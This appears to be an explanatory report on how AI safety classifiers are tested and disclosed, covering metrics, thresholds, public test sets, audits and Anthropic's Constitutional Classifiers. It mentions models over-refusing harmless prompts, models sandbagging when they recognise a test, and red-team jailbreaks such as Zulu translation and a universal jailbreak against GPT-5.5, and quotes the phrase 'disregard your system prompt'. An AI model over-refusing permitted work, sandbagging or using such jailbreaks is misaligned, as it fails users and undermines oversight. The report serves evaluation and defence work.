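# Safety classifier test results: public disclosure, independent audit and the risk of gaming

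## What is a safety classifier, and what does a test score say about it?

A safety classifier is a model that labels content as harmful or harmless under a stated policy. Vendors and researchers also call the classifier a guard model, a guardrail or a misuse filter. The content may be a user's message to an AI system, the system's reply, or a post on a social platform. Developers test these classifiers on collections of labelled examples and publish the scores. Companies and officials then rely on the scores when they decide whether to buy or permit a system.

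### From a message to a decision

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes how a classifier in a chatbot or an AI agent can sit on either side of the main model. An input guard checks the prompt before it reaches the main model, so the main model doesn't have to run if the prompt is blocked. An output guard checks the reply before the user sees it. It can catch problems that an input guard can't, such as an inappropriate picture that an image generator produces from an innocent request. However, the product may have to hold back the reply until the classifier has finished, which adds delay. Some products screen only prompts or only replies, and some classifiers score both in a single call. A social platform usually has no main model, so the classifier checks the posts themselves.

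Besides the text, the classifier needs a policy, and policies differ. NVIDIA's template for one of its classifiers lists 23 categories, including profanity and copyright as well as violence and malware. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) sort harm into 13 kinds in *WildGuard*, the paper behind an open classifier and test set from the Allen Institute for AI. They concede that a classifier with a different list may score worse on their test for that reason alone. Some classifiers take whatever policy the operator (the company that runs the product) supplies with each request. Artificial Analysis had to write policies for several of these to test them, so their scores partly depend on how it wrote them.

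Many classifiers give each item a score, often between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the classifier rates the item as more likely to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the software blocks items that score above it, shows a warning, or queues them for a person to review. An operator can also set two thresholds, for example to remove posts that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to moderators. Another platform could use the same classifier but remove everything above 0.6, which would give its users a very different experience.

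Other classifiers answer with a word, such as "harmful" or "yes", so they have a built-in threshold. Engineers can often get a numerical score from the probability that the model assigns to that word. Artificial Analysis converted every answer to safe or unsafe before scoring, so its comparison covers one operating point (a threshold and the resulting error rates) per configuration.

### The basic measures

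Suppose that a tester runs a classifier on 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 99 | 901 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 900, or 1%. Some testers instead report specificity, the share of harmless items that pass, which here is 99%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 90 of 99, or 91%. Recall and the false positive rate each depend on a single row of the table, so they don't change if the tester adds more harmless prompts of the same kind. Precision depends on both rows, so it can fall sharply in real traffic where harmful prompts are much rarer than one in ten.

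Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly, is 98.1% here. It is a poor measure of performance because a classifier that never flagged anything would still reach 90%.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.909 × 0.90 ÷ 1.809 = 0.90

(Many papers multiply F1 by 100 and report 90.) F1 can also be calculated directly from the counts, as twice the number of harmful items flagged (180) divided by the sum of that number, the 10 misses and the 9 false alarms (199). Misses and false alarms carry the same weight in this formula. A classifier that missed only 1 harmful prompt and wrongly flagged 20 harmless ones would therefore also get an F1 of 0.90, even though anyone worried about bomb-making instructions would much prefer it.

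AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes the classifier across all thresholds. The tester plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold and measures the area under the curve. The result equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher number than a randomly chosen harmless one (ties count half), so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The table above gives only one point on that curve, so the AUROC could be anything from 0.89 to 0.999, depending on the results at other thresholds. Probably the worse problem in practice is that a classifier with a high AUROC can have weak recall at the threshold a product uses, because most of the area lies at false positive rates that no operator would tolerate.

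### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harm but also stops more innocent people. The table below continues the invented example, with the original threshold in the middle row.

| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 900) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 1 | 70% | 0.1% | 99% | 0.82 |
| Middle | 90 | 9 | 90% | 1% | 91% | 0.90 |
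| Low | 97 | 90 | 97% | 10% | 52% | 0.68 |

All three rows show the same classifier, with the same AUROC. In the bottom row, it catches 7 more harmful prompts than in the middle row, but it also blocks 81 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed prompt would do, which F1 doesn't measure, though it falls from 0.90 to 0.68.

Real classifiers show a similar trade-off. Rao and colleagues tested several with Tulu-2, an open chat model, using 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts in a similar style. With no classifier, 79.8% of the attacks succeeded and the model refused none of the harmless prompts. One classifier, Aegis-Guard, has a defensive and a permissive version. With the defensive version, 12.4% of attacks succeeded and the system refused 16.0% of harmless prompts. With the permissive version, 32.7% of attacks succeeded and the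 system refused 3.6% of harmless prompts. Yet the two versions had the same average F1, 80.0, on five public test sets for detecting harmful prompts. A buyer who saw only that average would not know that the permissive version lets through more than twice as many attacks, or that the defensive version refuses more than four times as many harmless prompts.

A better classifier can reduce both errors at once. WildGuard, a classifier built by Rao and colleagues, cut the rate of successful attacks to 2.4% and refused 0.4% of the harmless prompts. These results warrant some caution because WildGuard's own developers ran the test, using attack prompts made by the same method as part of its training data.

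### Three public test sets

A public test set is a collection of labelled examples that anyone can download, including the developer whose classifier is being tested. Artificial Analysis based its comparison on three that come up often.

WildGuardTest came out with the WildGuard classifier. Rao and colleagues took 1,725 pairs of prompt and reply from a pool of synthetic text, and three annotators judged whether each prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. For the question about prompts, 1,699 items have a usable label, and 754 of them (44%) are harmful. They wanted the test to include many jailbreaks, which are requests reworded or wrapped in a story to get past a safeguard, because existing tools handled those badly. Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier had an F1 of 85.6 on the plain prompts in WildGuardTest and 46.1 on the disguised ones. They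 also wanted to measure refusals separately, because a harmless reply can still fail the user, as when a chatbot refuses to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

The annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they reached 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful replies. The final labels came from a majority vote, which is reasonable, but with this much disagreement, a gap of a point or two between classifiers on this test probably means little.

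*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts that real people typed into an open-source chatbot. Earlier tests of toxicity detection came mostly from social media, and chatbot conversations proved different enough that models trained on the older datasets did poorly on the new one. The test portion that Artificial Analysis ran has 5,083 prompts, which humans labelled for toxicity and jailbreaking. Only about 7% are toxic, which is closer to ordinary use than a set where nearly half the items are harmful. It also means that any recall figure from ToxicChat is calculated from roughly 350 prompts.

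XSTest is much smaller, with 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts (again 44% harmful), all written by hand. Röttger and colleagues designed *XSTest* (2023) to expose what they call exaggerated safety, where a model refuses a safe request because it superficially resembles an unsafe one, such as a question about how to "blow up" a balloon or "smash" a ball. They attributed these refusals to models being too sensitive to particular words. They tested chat models, and others have since used the set to check classifiers for false positives. A high false positive rate on XSTest suggests that a classifier has trouble with tricky wording, but it does not measure the share of everyday requests that a product will block.

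Artificial Analysis averages the F1 scores from the three sets with equal weight, so the 450 prompts in XSTest count as much as the 5,083 in ToxicChat. It tested only prompts, not replies, so its results leave out two of the three things WildGuardTest can measure.

A classifier's score can depend heavily on the choice of test. In 2024 results for OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier that developers can call over the internet, Rao and colleagues measured an F1 of 79.0 on OpenAI's own moderation test set, 25.4 on ToxicChat and 9.6 on the prompts of HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful help. Part of that spread must come from policy, because the service screened for toxic content and many dangerous requests are polite. All three scores are correct, but each applies only to one version of the classifier, at one threshold, against one set of labels.

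### Who wants the score, and who measured it

Developers need test scores to find a classifier's weak spots, decide whether it is ready, and persuade customers. Business customers want to know how the classifier's errors will affect their own products. Artificial Analysis suggests that a consumer chat service should favour letting safe content through, that a clinical tool or child-safety system should accept more false alarms to get higher recall, and that both should also consider delay and price. Users want their ordinary requests to go through and want protection from abuse, but will rarely see a score. Regulators want figures they can compare across companies, which is difficult at present because, as Artificial Analysis notes, there is no common standard for evaluating these models. Auditors care less about the score than about the evidence behind it, especially whether the developer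 tested the deployed configuration, meaning the exact version, threshold and surrounding system that users meet. Attackers can search the published results for the category with the lowest recall.

A developer can delay a product because it judges its own classifiers inadequate. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of someone misusing AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards that developers put in place "and how they test them". In a passage of the essay quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its "misuse classifiers", which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe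 more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches. It is separate from the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay and which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes as a proactive step.

An admission that costs a company sales is easier to believe than a boast, although Amodei also writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so the admission may also help the company. But an outsider can do little with the statement, because it doesn't give a test set, recall, false positive rate or standard. The classifiers may have missed too many attacks, or they may have caught enough only by blocking too many legitimate users, and these problems have different remedies.

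Anthropic's statement is a self-report, and so are the scores that Rao and colleagues give for WildGuard. Three kinds of evidence need separate names:

- A self-report is a result that a developer measures and publishes about its own system.
- A third-party benchmark is a result that an outsider obtains by running the system on a test that the outsider has chosen.
- An independent audit is an examination in which an outside party checks claims against evidence that the audited organisation does not simply choose to publish.

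The comparison by Artificial Analysis is a third-party benchmark. The firm made it in partnership with NVIDIA, and it ranks several NVIDIA classifiers. The firm says it did the analysis independently.

Amodei's proposals for legislation include all three kinds of scrutiny, or close equivalents. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the relevant passages and supports them. Companies would assess their own risks and publicly disclose serious incidents, and government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. Evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee would also judge whether a company's controls are adequate and "verify that they operate as described". According to Johnson, Anthropic has already brought in evaluators with this kind of access from METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

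## What must a published result state before it can be interpreted?

A reader needs more information before using a claim that a classifier has 90% recall, whether the claim comes from a self-report, a third-party benchmark or an audit. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, gives a fairly short list of what to report: a named test subset, definitions of the classes, the detector and its threshold, and the data used to choose both. It adds that publishing the number of items in each class next to the error rates would often be enough to make two results comparable. Safety classifiers need a longer list, mainly because people disagree about what is harmful and because attackers adapt.

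### The operating point

A developer can raise recall as far as it likes by lowering the threshold, so a recall figure needs the false positive rate at the same threshold beside it. AUROC doesn't supply this, because it covers all thresholds at once. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in the internal activity of a chat model rather than in the wording of the prompt. They ran each detector on four chat models against twelve families of attack, and set the thresholds to flag about 1% of harmless prompts from real users. No detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over the families. The highest average AUROC in the study was 0.962, for a detector called MTK on the model Llama 3, and there MTK caught 17.4%. (It flagged only 0.6% of harmless prompts in that test, so a threshold at exactly 1% would probably have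 caught somewhat more.)

The scores for one kind of attack often bunch together, so a small change in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of the attacks in one family at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% at a threshold that flagged 7.6%. The AUROC for that family, 0.942, does not show this jump.

The report also has to state what counts as a flag. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited CASCADE, their own detector of prompt injection (text that tries to override an AI system's instructions). CASCADE can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. One run without its optional review model gives 94.8% recall and an 11.7% false positive rate if a referral counts as a flag, but 0.8% and 1.5% if only a block counts. A buyer couldn't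 tell from either pair of figures that the system referred 68.5% of all requests to a person, which is more than most products could handle.

A published threshold means little unless the report also states the error rates at that threshold and which data the developer used to choose it. For *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same model five times with different random seeds and picked the threshold with the best F1 each time. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the resulting error rates were similar.

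### One threshold for every test set

A developer with ten test sets can tune the threshold separately for each and publish ten excellent scores. The scores are genuine, but no product could reproduce all ten, because a product normally applies one threshold to every message and doesn't know which test set the message resembles. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) identify this per-dataset tuning and undisclosed operating points as a systematic weakness of published evaluations. They propose a remedy and apply it to Gate, their own detector of prompt injection and jailbreaks.

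The test uses a single threshold for all 16 public datasets, chosen to give the highest F1 while flagging at most 1% of the pooled harmless prompts. At that threshold, Gate has 95.4% recall and an F1 of 97.4. Without the limit on false positives, F1 rises to 98.7 and the false positive rate to 4.2%, so a developer who cared only about F1 would have published the setting with four times as many false alarms.

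Their results also show roughly how much per-dataset tuning can raise a score. On ILION-Bench, a set built around role-playing prompts, Gate's F1 is 74.6 at the common threshold and 83.6 at a threshold retuned for that dataset. On BIPIA, a small set of attacks hidden in outside content, retuning raises F1 from 80.2 to 91.9. Those gains are larger than most gaps between Gate and its best rival in the same table.

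Goehausen and Sousa compare products at matched false positive rates. If a rival has a published false positive rate on a dataset, they adjust Gate's threshold to produce the same rate there before comparing F1 scores. On one dataset, Gate has an F1 of 91.7 and a rival called Vigil has 61.5, both at a false positive rate of 1.2%.

The method is sound, but Goehausen and Sousa's use of it has some problems. They choose the matching threshold on the same examples they use for scoring, which they acknowledge slightly inflates Gate's score. For every rival except Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, the main table includes a matched comparison only if retuning raises Gate's score. Matching is also impossible for many rivals, because their developers publish the false positive rate less often than any other measure. The method is probably more useful to readers than the ranking, since Goehausen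 and Sousa are evaluating their own detector.

### False positives on ordinary traffic

A false positive rate depends on which harmless messages the tester used. Many testers use tidy collections of instructions, such as Dolly, which staff at the software company Databricks wrote. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of Dolly prompts. At that threshold, they tested MTK on harmless prompts that real chatbot users had typed, taken from ToxicChat, and MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of them, depending on the chat model.

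They then reset the threshold using real users' prompts, which brought the false positive rate back to about 5% but cut MTK's average detection rate on Llama 2 from 96.5% to 57.0%. A developer could truthfully publish the 96.5% next to "5% false positives", but a customer with ordinary users would get either far more false alarms than that or far less protection.

Some users will get far more false positives than the average. The strongest detector that Shire and Kim trained flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31.4% of harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics. A simpler detector in their study flagged a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. They note that the 31.4% doesn't predict any product's false positive rate, which depends on how often its users raise such topics. If one harmless message in twenty did, the overall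 rate would be about 2.7%, more than double the rate on ordinary prompts. The rate would be higher still for a company that makes security software. A useful report gives both rates, clearly labelled, so that customers can estimate the rate for their own traffic.

### How rare the harm is

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all content that is harmful. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

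precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has 91% precision when one message in ten is harmful, but about 8% when one in a thousand is. The table below shows the calculation for 100,000 messages. Its last column gives the precision that Shire and Kim calculated for their strongest detector, which has an F1 of 0.988 on their main test.

| Base rate | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | Precision of the PIDS-Bench detector |
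|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% | 0.893 |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% | 0.431 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% | 0.070 |

The classifier is equally good in the top and bottom rows. Precision is lower in the bottom row because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by far more, so the same 1% false positive rate produces more false alarms per harmful message. Keeping precision at 91% with one harmful message in a thousand would take a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 harmless messages.

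The classifier can still be useful despite its low precision. In the bottom row, it catches 90 of 100 harmful messages and leaves 1,089 messages for a person or a slower model to check instead of 100,000. But it would be a poor basis for banning accounts automatically, since 11 of every 12 flagged messages are innocent.

Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of items that are harmful. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about precision in use from a figure measured on a test set in which half the items are harmful. F1 has the same weakness because it is calculated partly from precision. The report should state the base rate in the test set and, if the developer knows it, the base rate in real traffic. Readers can then calculate precision and F1 for new traffic from its base rate, recall and the false positive rate, provided that the last two are about the same as in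 the test.

### Whose definition of harm

A tester counts a classifier's errors against a set of labels, and the meaning of those labels depends on the test set. Public test sets define harm differently, and some label the prompt alone while others label a question together with its answer. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a system that applies whatever safety policy its operator supplies, checked examples from several test sets against a single policy and had to reverse some of the labels. It notes that the original labels weren't necessarily wrong, since they may have followed another policy. A published result therefore needs to include or link to the policy behind its labels.

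A published result should also state who or what applied the policy. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a detector reached an AUROC of 0.998 on 2,995 examples whose labels exactly matched a rule about role-play phrases. It scored 0.527, barely better than guessing, against the actual behaviour of AI agents. The behavioural sample was small and the two sets of examples were different, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone. Still, a near-perfect score is much less impressive when a simple phrase rule could have produced all the labels.

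Labels from a careful-looking process can also be wrong. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight of CASCADE's supposed false positives and found that one was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system. The detector had flagged it correctly, and the error was in a label inherited from another dataset. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 chatbot replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them. A report should state whether people, a rule or another model supplied the labels, and how often two labellers agreed.

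### Categories, languages and populations

A detector's average score can be high even when it protects one important group of messages poorly. Shire and Kim tested a detector based on the small language model DistilBERT on medical, legal, financial and programming text. Its recall was at least 99% in the first three domains but 43.5% in programming. Its false positive rate on legal text was about 25%, although that figure varied widely between training runs. From the overall F1 of 0.889, a reader could not tell that the detector missed more than half the attacks in programming or that a law firm using it might lose a quarter of its legitimate requests.

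The language of a prompt can matter as much as its subject. One attack family in *Beyond AUROC* translates the harmful request into Zulu. At the threshold for 5% false positives on Llama 2, MTK caught 3.4% of these attacks, compared with 93.6% of attacks from AutoDAN, a method that evolves jailbreak templates automatically. PIDS-Bench contains only English, so its results don't apply to other languages. Goehausen and Sousa included multilingual test sets but list attacks in less common languages as a gap in their evaluation.

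Results also depend on who wrote the test messages. Shire and Kim's strongest detector flagged 37.0% of the harmless security-related prompts from real chatbot conversations, but only 4.7% of those from Dolly. Part of this gap comes from the form of the prompts, because the detector is more likely to flag text that gives the model a role or a command, but a smaller effect of the source remained after they accounted for that. A developer that tests on its own employees' writing could easily miss the high rate of false alarms on real users' messages.

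Breaking results down by group makes each figure less certain, because each group contains fewer items. In *Beyond AUROC*, three of the twelve attack families have fewer than 50 prompts. A published result should therefore state the number of items in each group next to that group's score.

### Sample size and the interval

The hypothetical classifier in the first section caught 90 of 100 harmful prompts. If those prompts were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 83% to 94%. It wrongly flagged 9 of 900 harmless prompts, which gives an interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.9% for its false positive rate. At a base rate of one harmful prompt in a thousand, that interval means precision could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, even if recall were exactly 90%. To show that a false positive rate is below 0.009%, a tester would need more than 33,000 harmless prompts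 with no false alarms.

The usual formulas also assume that the items are independent, but often they aren't. CASCADE's test set has 5,000 records, but Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that about two thirds of them are texts placed inside one of five fixed templates, and nearly all of those texts also appear elsewhere in the set. They counted at most 1,286 independent groups. Accounting for this grouping widened the interval for CASCADE's false positive rate from 10.2–13.4% to 9.6–13.9%.

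The templates caused a worse problem than the narrow interval. Each template appeared with only harmful or only harmless texts, so a rule based only on the template caught 72.8% of the harmful records with no false positives. On texts without templates or duplicates, CASCADE's recall fell from 94.8% to 85.8% and its false positive rate rose from 11.7% to 21.1%. Readers could not have detected this problem from a confidence interval, so a report has to describe how the developer built the test set as well as its size.

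A published result should also state how many runs the developer made and which one it published. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the MTK evaluation with about 50 random seeds for each chat model. The seed in the official release had the highest average AUROC on three of the models and the second highest on the fourth. They don't conclude why, and there may be an innocent explanation. But on one model, Mistral, detection of one attack family ranged from 0% to 100% across the seeds, so a result from one seed can be very misleading.

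### Overlap between training and test data

A classifier may do well on a test item because it has already seen that item or a very similar one. CASCADE compares each request with a stored set of 561 reference texts, 412 of which also appear word for word in its test set. Among harmful test texts without a template, it caught 92.4% of those that were also in the reference set and 83.2% of the others.

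When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş removed every shared record from the test, overall recall barely changed, from 94.8% to 94.9%, so a quick check would have missed the effect of the overlap. Most of the shared records were of the harder kind, so removing them also made the test easier, which offset the recall lost by removing the overlap. A developer's statement that it removed duplicates and got the same score is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. The developer has to compare results on items of similar difficulty.

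Developers often can't rule out overlap between test and training data, because they build on a language model that somebody else trained. Goehausen and Sousa write that well-known public sets of prompt injections have almost certainly entered the training data of modern models, including the one behind their own detector. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) proposes a standard disclosure form with a field for the steps the evaluator took against contamination, and "unknown" is an accepted answer. Allowing that answer seems wise, because a developer that has to choose between "clean" and "contaminated" will be tempted to write "clean". Readers who see "unknown" know to give the score less weight.

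### The version and the deployed configuration

A score applies to one version of a classifier in one setting, and small changes to either can affect it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied simple classifiers that read the internal activity of a language model. They kept each classifier and its threshold fixed and replaced the language model with an updated public release. In the worst of 18 cases, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In 11 of the 18, it at least doubled or at least halved, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

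If an update to the main model raises every score by about the same amount, harmful items still rank above harmless ones, so AUROC doesn't change, but many more harmless items cross the old threshold. A classifier that reads only text wouldn't shift in this way when the main model changes, though an update to the classifier itself could have the same effect. The report should therefore give the versions of both the main model and the classifier, and the date of the test.

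Even developers can be mistaken about what they tested. An early version of the CASCADE paper presented the results of one component, a set of hand-written rules, as those of the complete system. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş later went through the records, they found four possible values for the review threshold in the released code, and the deployment files contained one that was inconsistent with the records. They had to infer the real value from patterns in the scores. In their checklist, they therefore ask developers to release the decision on each test item, along with the score and threshold used to make it.

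A developer may also knowingly test a different version of its product from the one it deploys. Goehausen and Sousa state that the deployed version of Gate has had further training on internal data, so its results may differ from those in their paper. The extra training may well improve Gate, but the published scores don't measure its effect.

### Results with and without the safeguards

When a chatbot with a classifier refuses a harmful request, either the classifier or the chat model may have stopped it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures the classifier's share of these refusals. The share was 0% when the attack came through a channel the classifier didn't read, 41–45% when the classifier read what the attacker had sent, and 99% when the evaluator gave the classifier the plain request behind the attack, which it would never see in real use. Reports normally describe all three set-ups in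 the same way, so a customer could pay for a classifier that contributes nothing.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue more broadly in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that AI systems should be tested both with and without their safeguards. A system may look safe only because its model lacks dangerous knowledge, in which case good results are weak evidence that the same safeguards would protect a more capable successor. A test with the safeguards on also doesn't show how much damage a user could do after getting past them, or after stealing the model and removing them.

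Four models from 2024 were tested on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry and then on realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but they answered only 55% and 45% of the knowledge questions correctly. Compliance rates alone would put o1 in the same group as these two, although a failure of its safeguards would be more dangerous because its answers about chemistry are more often correct.

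Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their example has limits. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough not to trigger the safeguards, and their cut-offs for calling a model safe or concerning were arbitrary. One objection to the proposal is that detailed scores for dangerous knowledge could help attackers choose a model. To partly address this, they suggest a minimum disclosure in which a company would say only whether its model passes a danger threshold the company set in advance.

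The equivalent test for a classifier takes little work. The tester runs the same attacks with the classifier off and on, and records which component stopped each one. The WildGuard paper reports the first part of this test, comparing how often attacks on a chat model succeeded with and without the classifier.

### How hard the attacker tried

Recall on a fixed list of attacks measures protection against people who copy attacks from that list. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of jailbreak attempts and an attacker tries 20 wordings of a request. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 88%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an operator may ban the account before the twentieth, but the calculation shows why a report must state how many tries the attacker had.

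*Beyond AUROC*, PIDS-Bench and Gate's evaluation all rely mainly on attacks that don't change in response to the detector. All three papers say that their recall figures therefore likely overstate how well the detectors would catch a determined attacker. The low detection rates in *Beyond AUROC* are more worrying because the attacker there wasn't trying to fool the detector.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first write down what the safeguard must prevent, which kinds of attacker they have in mind, and what they assume about those attackers. Developers should then test regularly, since new jailbreaks keep appearing. A classifier that only has to stop curious teenagers needs a different test from one that has to stop a skilled, well-funded team, and a single recall figure can't measure performance against both.

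OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how experts at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied for testing. They used OpenAI's own coding agent to build software that inserted the pattern into the conversation and kept it there across turns. Typing prompts by hand might have made the safeguards look much stronger. OpenAI also notes that a test with an unrealistically large budget can overstate the danger.

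### OpenAI's list for outside evaluators

The same playbook ends with a list of what a third-party report on a frontier AI system should state, subject to security and confidentiality:

- **The claim:** whether the test compares systems, estimates the most that a model can do, or examines safeguards.
- **Evaluation content:** enough about the tasks to show which skills, behaviours or failures they test.
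- **The tested system:** the model, its reasoning setting, its tools and safeguards, and the harness (the software around the model that lets it carry out a task).
- **The budget:** the number of turns, tokens and attempts, with the time and money spent.
- **Elicitation:** what the evaluators did to draw out the behaviour, and how closely the test resembles the situation in the claim.
- **Validity checks:** how they looked for problems such as contamination, refusals that obscure the result, or a model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, and how confirmed cases changed the score.

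The requirement to state the claim is probably the most useful one for classifiers. "Our filter resists the public jailbreaks in this dataset" and "our filter stops experts from getting help with a cyberattack" need very different evidence, and readers can't tell from a recall figure alone which claim is being made.

OpenAI has an interest in this list because it is proposing standards for the people who evaluate it, but much of the list would make evaluations harder on developers, particularly the advice to use the strongest credible attack. The list covers AI systems in general and doesn't mention false positives or base rates, which is a bigger problem for this report. An evaluator could follow all of it and still approve a classifier that blocks a third of legitimate users. The table below therefore combines OpenAI's points with those specific to classifiers.

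| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Claim | What is the result supposed to show? |
| Operating point | What counts as a flag, at which threshold, and on which data did the developer choose it? |
| False positive rate on ordinary traffic | How many legitimate users will the classifier stop? |
| Base rate | What share of the flags will be right in real use? |
| Policy and source of labels | Harmful according to whom? |
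| Results by category, language and population | For which harms and which users does it work worst? |
| Sample size, interval and number of runs | How much of the score could be luck? |
| Overlap of training and test data | Had the classifier seen the test items, or close copies, before? |
| Version and deployed configuration | Is this the system that users meet? |
| Results with and without safeguards | How much of the protection comes from the classifier? |
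| Attacker effort | Who tried to get past it, and with what time, tools and number of attempts? |

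## What do developers publish about their classifiers, and what does silence mean?

Developers usually publish only some of these items. Anthropic and OpenAI have released fairly detailed figures for several classifiers, while most companies that sell child-safety classifiers have released almost none. Buyers therefore also have to interpret what the missing figures mean.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

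Anthropic built these classifiers to stop people from getting help from its Claude models with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The name comes from a "constitution", a written list of principles that separates permitted content (recipes for mustard) from forbidden content (recipes for mustard gas). Anthropic uses the list to generate synthetic training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first design, which has separate classifiers for inputs and outputs.

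Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives results for two versions of the system. In a test of the prototype, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, despite a reward of up to $15,000. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and the announcement doesn't give that refusal rate.

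Anthropic tested the updated version on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic measured this small increase on the updated version but ran the long human test on the earlier one. The 4.4% may also understate the real success rate, because Anthropic generated both the test prompts and the training data, and both imitate known jailbreaks.

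A public demonstration partly filled the gap. Over a week, 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours attacking the updated system. Four got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. In some ways this was easier than a real attack, because an automated grader told people when they had succeeded and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, Anthropic published a failure that readers could not have predicted from the earlier figures.

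*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A probe, a classifier that takes little compute and reads the main model's internal activity, screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier that reads the prompt and reply together. Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, as a "shadow deployment" (normally one that records decisions without acting on them). It flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers then made about 198,000 attempts to beat it over 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. They found no attack that worked on all eight.

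Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, including any real attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, mistakenly calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate. If attacks are rare, the actual false positive rate is at most about 0.05%, because wrongly flagged queries can't outnumber flagged queries. But that is an average over all users, and the rate is probably higher for chemists and biologists. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers, but they don't give the rate.

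The summary also gives an 87% drop in refusals, but that figure is much less reliable than the 0.05% refusal rate. The 87% comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues retested the older design themselves, their version refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about 32%. Two intermediate designs in the same table refused even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

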